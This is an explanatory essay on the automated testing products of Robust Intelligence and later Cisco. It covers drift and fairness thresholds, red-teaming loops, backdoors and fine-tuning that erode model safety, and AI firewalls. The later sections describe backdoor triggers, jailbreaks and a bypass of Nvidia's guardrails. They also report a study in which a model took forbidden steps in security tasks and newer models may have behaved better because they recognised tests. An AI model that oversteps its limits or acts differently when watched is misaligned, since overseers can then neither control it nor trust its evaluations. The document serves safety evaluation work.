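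Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the thresholds. In a post on customising the platform, Robust Intelligence (2023) described settings labelled "Less Sensitive" and "More Sensitive". Adjustable settings are reasonable because a fraud model and a film recommender need different standards, but a team with a deadline could also use them to turn a failure into a pass. Experts also disagree on the right defaults. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one. The monitoring tool described in Evidently AI's *Data drift parameters* flags drift at 0.1, so a shift of 0.15 in a model's labels would fail there but pass under Robust Intelligence's defaults.

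Strict thresholds cause false alarms, especially when a bank runs many tests. One of the platform's tests for numeric inputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, flagged differences that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If a bank ran it daily on 44 features that weren't drifting, it would still flag about 13 a month. Combining the result with the estimated effect on the model should lower the severity assigned to some of these false alarms. Some real drift is also expected, such as a seasonal change in loan applications. The vendor DataRobot lets users exclude features with expected drift from its alerts, according to its *Data Drift Settings*.

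Fairness tests can conflict even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group would repay, compared with 400 of 1,000 in another, and a bank's model approves exactly those people. It passes the equal opportunity test, which compares the share of good applicants the model accepts in each group. It fails demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, because 40% divided by 60% is about 0.67, below the 0.8 needed to pass. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 80 people in the second group who would default, reject 100 in the first who would repay, or combine the two. The bank has to judge for itself whether the groups' underlying rates should be equal. Robust Intelligence recommended demographic parity for users who believe they should be, even if the measured rates differ.

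Customers could fill some of the gaps in the suite by uploading a Python file that defined a new test, and could keep running it after release. A bank could use this to check that a raise never causes an applicant to be denied a loan, similar to the salary rule in the LaZ study. It could also add measures such as the revenue from each prediction. These additions make the suite more useful to a bank that knows its weak points, but they don't help with weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

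### The Expedia contract

The travel company Expedia signed up in September 2020 after a cold message on LinkedIn, according to Warner, whose account comes from Robust Intelligence's investor. Expedia used predictive models to estimate whether a customer would buy a given room or ticket. The interest in quality assurance came from its vice-president of data science, who employed many PhD researchers who were weak at coding. The vice-president thought the software could find faults in their models.

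The software didn't exist at that point. Robust Intelligence had shown Expedia a realistic mock-up made with the design tool Figma. "Shit, now we have to make this work," Oshiba remembered thinking. Expedia provided enough sample data to try out the technology but not to get it working at scale, so the founders hoped the contract negotiations would drag on. Three months before the planned delivery, seven of the company's twelve staff quit, discouraged that it had won only one customer in a year and a half. The remaining five delivered the software on time.

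The sale to Expedia shows that a large company wanted automated quality checks enough to buy them on the basis of a mock-up, but not that the checks worked. Warner doesn't report how many faults the software found there or whether the models improved, and gives no independent measurement of its effect. The platform's documentation explains what the tests do but isn't evidence of how much they helped customers. Measuring that would require comparing similar models built with and without the platform and counting the failures that reached users.

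## Automated red-teaming of language models

In January 2023 Robust Intelligence was close to signing a seven-figure contract with a large consulting firm when the firm's chief executive came back from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where language models had dominated the talk. The chief executive now doubted that a company that tested predictive models was still relevant. Other customers put their spending on hold too, according to Warner. Singer proposed that Oshiba lead a team of two engineers to build a working prototype of a firewall for generative AI within six weeks. The team would then release a new version every six weeks, each with more test cases and protections. Within six months the whole company was working on safeguards for language models.

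The post dates on Robust Intelligence's *The AI Security blog* fit this account. In February 2023 the company was writing about fairness tests and cloud deployment. On 31 March it published a post on prompt injection against OpenAI's GPT-4, and by June it was publishing risk assessments of generative models.

The older tests were hard to apply to language models. A loan model returns one of seven grades, which a program can compare with the correct grade. But a chatbot can answer a borrower's question well in thousands of ways, so there is usually no single correct answer to compare with. The tester has to write prompts instead of altering rows in a table, and needs a way to judge free text.

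### Static and dynamic testing

For a language model, Oshiba's static tests examine the files and training data, while dynamic tests send prompts and judge the replies. Dynamic tests can miss a backdoor. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. The original model gave harmful replies to 1.8% of harmful requests. The retrained version did so for 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen only a slight increase in harmful replies.

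A static check of the training data might have caught the problem, but only with a good enough filter. In the researchers' test on 100 openly harmful requests, three existing moderation tools flagged between 4% and 17%, while GPT-4 with a detailed rubric flagged all of them. *Updates on AISI's work*, the news page of Britain's AI Security Institute, includes an October 2025 finding that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

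### The red-teaming loop

Algorithmic red-teaming automates the dynamic part. Products differ in the details, but the general loop is:

1. Choose the kinds of failure to look for, such as revealing another customer's balance or helping with fraud.
2. Have a program, often another language model, generate attempts to cause each kind.
3. Send the attempts to the model and score the replies.
4. Report the failure rate for each kind.
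5. Repeat after a change to the model, its instructions or the data it can reach.

Reported harmfulness rates depend on how replies are scored. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules on prohibited uses, the request, the reply and a rubric, and had it score the reply from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" was the share of replies that scored 5. A team that also counted the 4s would report a higher rate for the same model.

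The judge also makes mistakes, and these matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a bad reply to 1% of 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of the bad replies but also flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag 90 real failures and 198 harmless replies, for a reported failure rate of 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the flagged replies are fine, but someone has to read them to find that out. If the bank changes the judge between rounds, it can't tell whether a change in the failure rate comes from the chatbot or the judge.

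### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

The main reason Oshiba gave Help Net Security for retesting was that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can break its alignment. Qi and colleagues had published good evidence for this ten months earlier. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on popular public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model the same 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.

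| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

With Alpaca, Llama-2's harmful replies rose from 1 to 53 out of 330. The "before" figures for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept the same before and after. Deliberate sabotage did much more damage, with ten openly harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%.

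Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety unevenly. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a bank that looked only at the overall rate could miss a larger rise in fraud. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but didn't undo it. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7%, more than three times its rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues recommended running an automated red-teaming test after fine-tuning and not releasing models that fail it.

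Robust Intelligence published its own test of fine-tuning in May 2024, now online as Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*. The company became interested in the subject partly through a pilot with a Fortune 100 customer, its first paying customer for generative AI. According to Warner, the company discovered through the pilot that businesses were exposing models to new risks by fine-tuning them.

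The company compared Llama-2-7B with three variants that Microsoft researchers had adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It used 250 prompts from a public benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. Each reply was scored from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness. The original model scored above 1 for harmfulness on 1.6% of prompts, or four replies. The variants did so on 26.4% to 27.6%. They scored slightly lower than the original for understanding, so better comprehension doesn't explain the difference.

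Cisco wrongly summarises this as "over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response". The variants were about 17 times as likely to do so. The figure of 22 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of harmful replies divided by the number of harmless ones. Cisco correctly describes it as "greater odds" later in the same post.

This was also a weaker experiment than the one by Qi and colleagues. Robust Intelligence didn't do the fine-tuning, so it couldn't hold everything else constant. Its post describes the variants as derived from Llama-2-7B but quotes a training description that names LLaMA-7B, which leaves some doubt about which base model was used. The variants had been trained extensively on specialist texts, so a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on a few hundred loan brochures might do less damage.

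Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, that the more the fine-tuning data resembled the data used in a model's safety training, the weaker the safeguards became. A bank that rents a model usually can't see the model's safety-training data, so it can't predict which of its own datasets are risky.

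*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety results varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A rise from 5% to 32% is probably too large to be explained by this variation, but a bank that sees its failure rate go from 5% to 7% after one fine-tuning run may be seeing nothing more. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning a few times to find out.

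Fine-tuning may also undo a different kind of safeguard, the filtering of training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein models whose makers had filtered the data for safety. The filtering worked, but it was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its chatbot, runs 300 random attempts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

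*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. To get below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 clean attempts.

However, generated attempts are often not independent. If the 300 prompts are ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and the model handles all rewordings of an idea the same way, the bank has ten independent results instead of 300. The upper limit is then about 26%.

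The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker can keep trying. A chatbot with a 0.5% failure rate has a 22% chance of no failures in 300 attempts. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A skilled attacker learns from each reply and searches for weak points, much as the attacks on the loan model searched for the most harmful changes. If only one prompt in a million works, 300 random attempts will almost certainly fail, but a search may succeed. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A red-teaming product that only replays a fixed list of prompts gives little evidence about such attackers.

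### Software and human testers

Critics have questioned whether red-teaming deserves the trust that companies and governments place in it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six past exercises and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers or what should happen with the results, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The warning applies to both human and automated red-teaming. In some exercises, people with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful replies were easy to get there, while experts with more time explored risks in more detail. When language models did the testing, the classifiers that scored the replies had often been trained on existing datasets and recognised only certain kinds of offensive text.

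The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) criticizes tools more directly. It says that standard evaluation tools alone can't adequately confirm that a system's safeguards work, and that testers should consider how the system is built and used. For example, a standard tool may ask the bank's chatbot for a stranger's balance, while a tester who knows the bank might ask about a joint account after a divorce, where the right answer depends on the bank's own rules. The guide still includes a list of tools, and it recommends continuous red-teaming because attack methods keep changing.

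That recommendation is hard to follow by hand, because the bank would have to repeat thousands of attempts after every fine-tuning run. Human testers would also get tired or vary their wording, which makes it harder to compare versions of the model. Software can send the same prompts each time.

Cisco makes this argument in terms of speed, claiming in *Security for the Agentic Era* that its software does in minutes what would take a human analyst weeks. TechTarget reported that Cisco executive Jeetu Patel put the usual time for validating a model at seven to ten weeks and Cisco's at 30 seconds. These are a vendor's figures, and the seven to ten weeks may include work that the software doesn't do, such as deciding what counts as a failure or fixing the problems. They also measure only time. Comparing how well people and software find faults would require giving both the same model and counting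 the distinct, serious faults each found.

The UK AISI technique shows that software can find new ways past a defence, but people still had to design the search and choose its goal.

### Models that recognise a test

Human and automated testers both have a problem if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a security exercise. They put eight models through 100 simulated security tasks and recorded whether each stayed within its instructions. Mythos 5 took the most serious forbidden step in 60% of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 took it in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

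That looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. A model may also be able to recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment.

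A model that suspects its environment is fake can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might take a forbidden step in an environment it believes is fake but not in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of a failure.

These were long tasks in which the models acted as agents, and short questions to a bank's chatbot may give fewer clues. But a fixed set of obviously harmful prompts doesn't look much like ordinary customer traffic. If a vendor updates its model and the bank's failure rate falls from 3% to zero, the bank should check the result with prompts that resemble real conversations before it relaxes any other safeguard.

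### From test results to the AI firewall

Robust Intelligence also concluded from its fine-tuning test that, because fine-tuning can damage the safeguards inside a model, a company needs a separate layer outside the model that fine-tuning can't affect, such as an AI firewall.

Customers can use red-teaming results to configure the firewall. In a diagram by Cisco (2025), the software tests the model, produces a score and recommends guardrails, which are rules or filters for particular kinds of content. The customer adds them to the firewall, and testing starts again when someone tunes the model or a new threat appears. Cisco says its software tests for more than 200 subcategories of threat and then generates guardrails specific to the model. Oshiba had asked for a firewall that works with any model, which is compatible with model-specific guardrails if the firewall stays the same and only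 its settings change.

Testing guardrails with the same prompts used to design them can produce misleadingly good results. Suppose 2,000 red-teaming prompts cause 40 failures, and a bank adds guardrails that block all 40. If it runs the same prompts again, the failure rate will drop from 2% to zero. The bank needs new prompts to find out whether the guardrails stop other attacks. It should also send ordinary questions through the firewall to see how many are wrongly blocked. If the firewall blocks 0.5% of 10,000 legitimate messages a day, 50 messages a day will go unanswered.

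Firewalls can fail under attack too. In 2023, Robust Intelligence's researchers got past Nvidia's guardrails and obtained personal information from a supposedly secure database, according to Harvard Magazine. Singer told the magazine that AI vulnerabilities can never be fully resolved, because methods of attack will evolve along with the technology. A bank should therefore red-team the model and firewall together to see what an attacker can achieve, and also test the model alone to see how much depends on the firewall.

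### What Cisco kept

Cisco launched AI Defense in January 2025, according to Cloud Communications' *Cisco Redefines Security for the Agentic Era with AI Defense Expansion*. TechTarget reported that the product used Robust Intelligence's technology and language models that the data company Scale AI had helped to improve. By 2026 the product had three lines that closely match the steps Oshiba described in 2024. Cisco (2026) calls them AI Supply Chain Risk Management, which covers scanning models and other components from outside suppliers; AI Validation, which covers algorithmic red-teaming; and AI Runtime, which covers protection while an application is in use.

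Cisco describes AI Validation as an assessment of a model's safety and security vulnerabilities, whereas the older platform also tested predictive models for drift, accuracy and unequal treatment of groups.

In other respects the testing has expanded. The 2026 version can hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies, which is closer to how a real attacker works than sending a fixed list of prompts is. It also tests agents and works in several languages. Cisco added scanning for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. These connections give companies another reason to retest. If the bank lets its chatbot make payments, a prompt that used to produce only a bad answer might now move money, even though the model hasn't changed.
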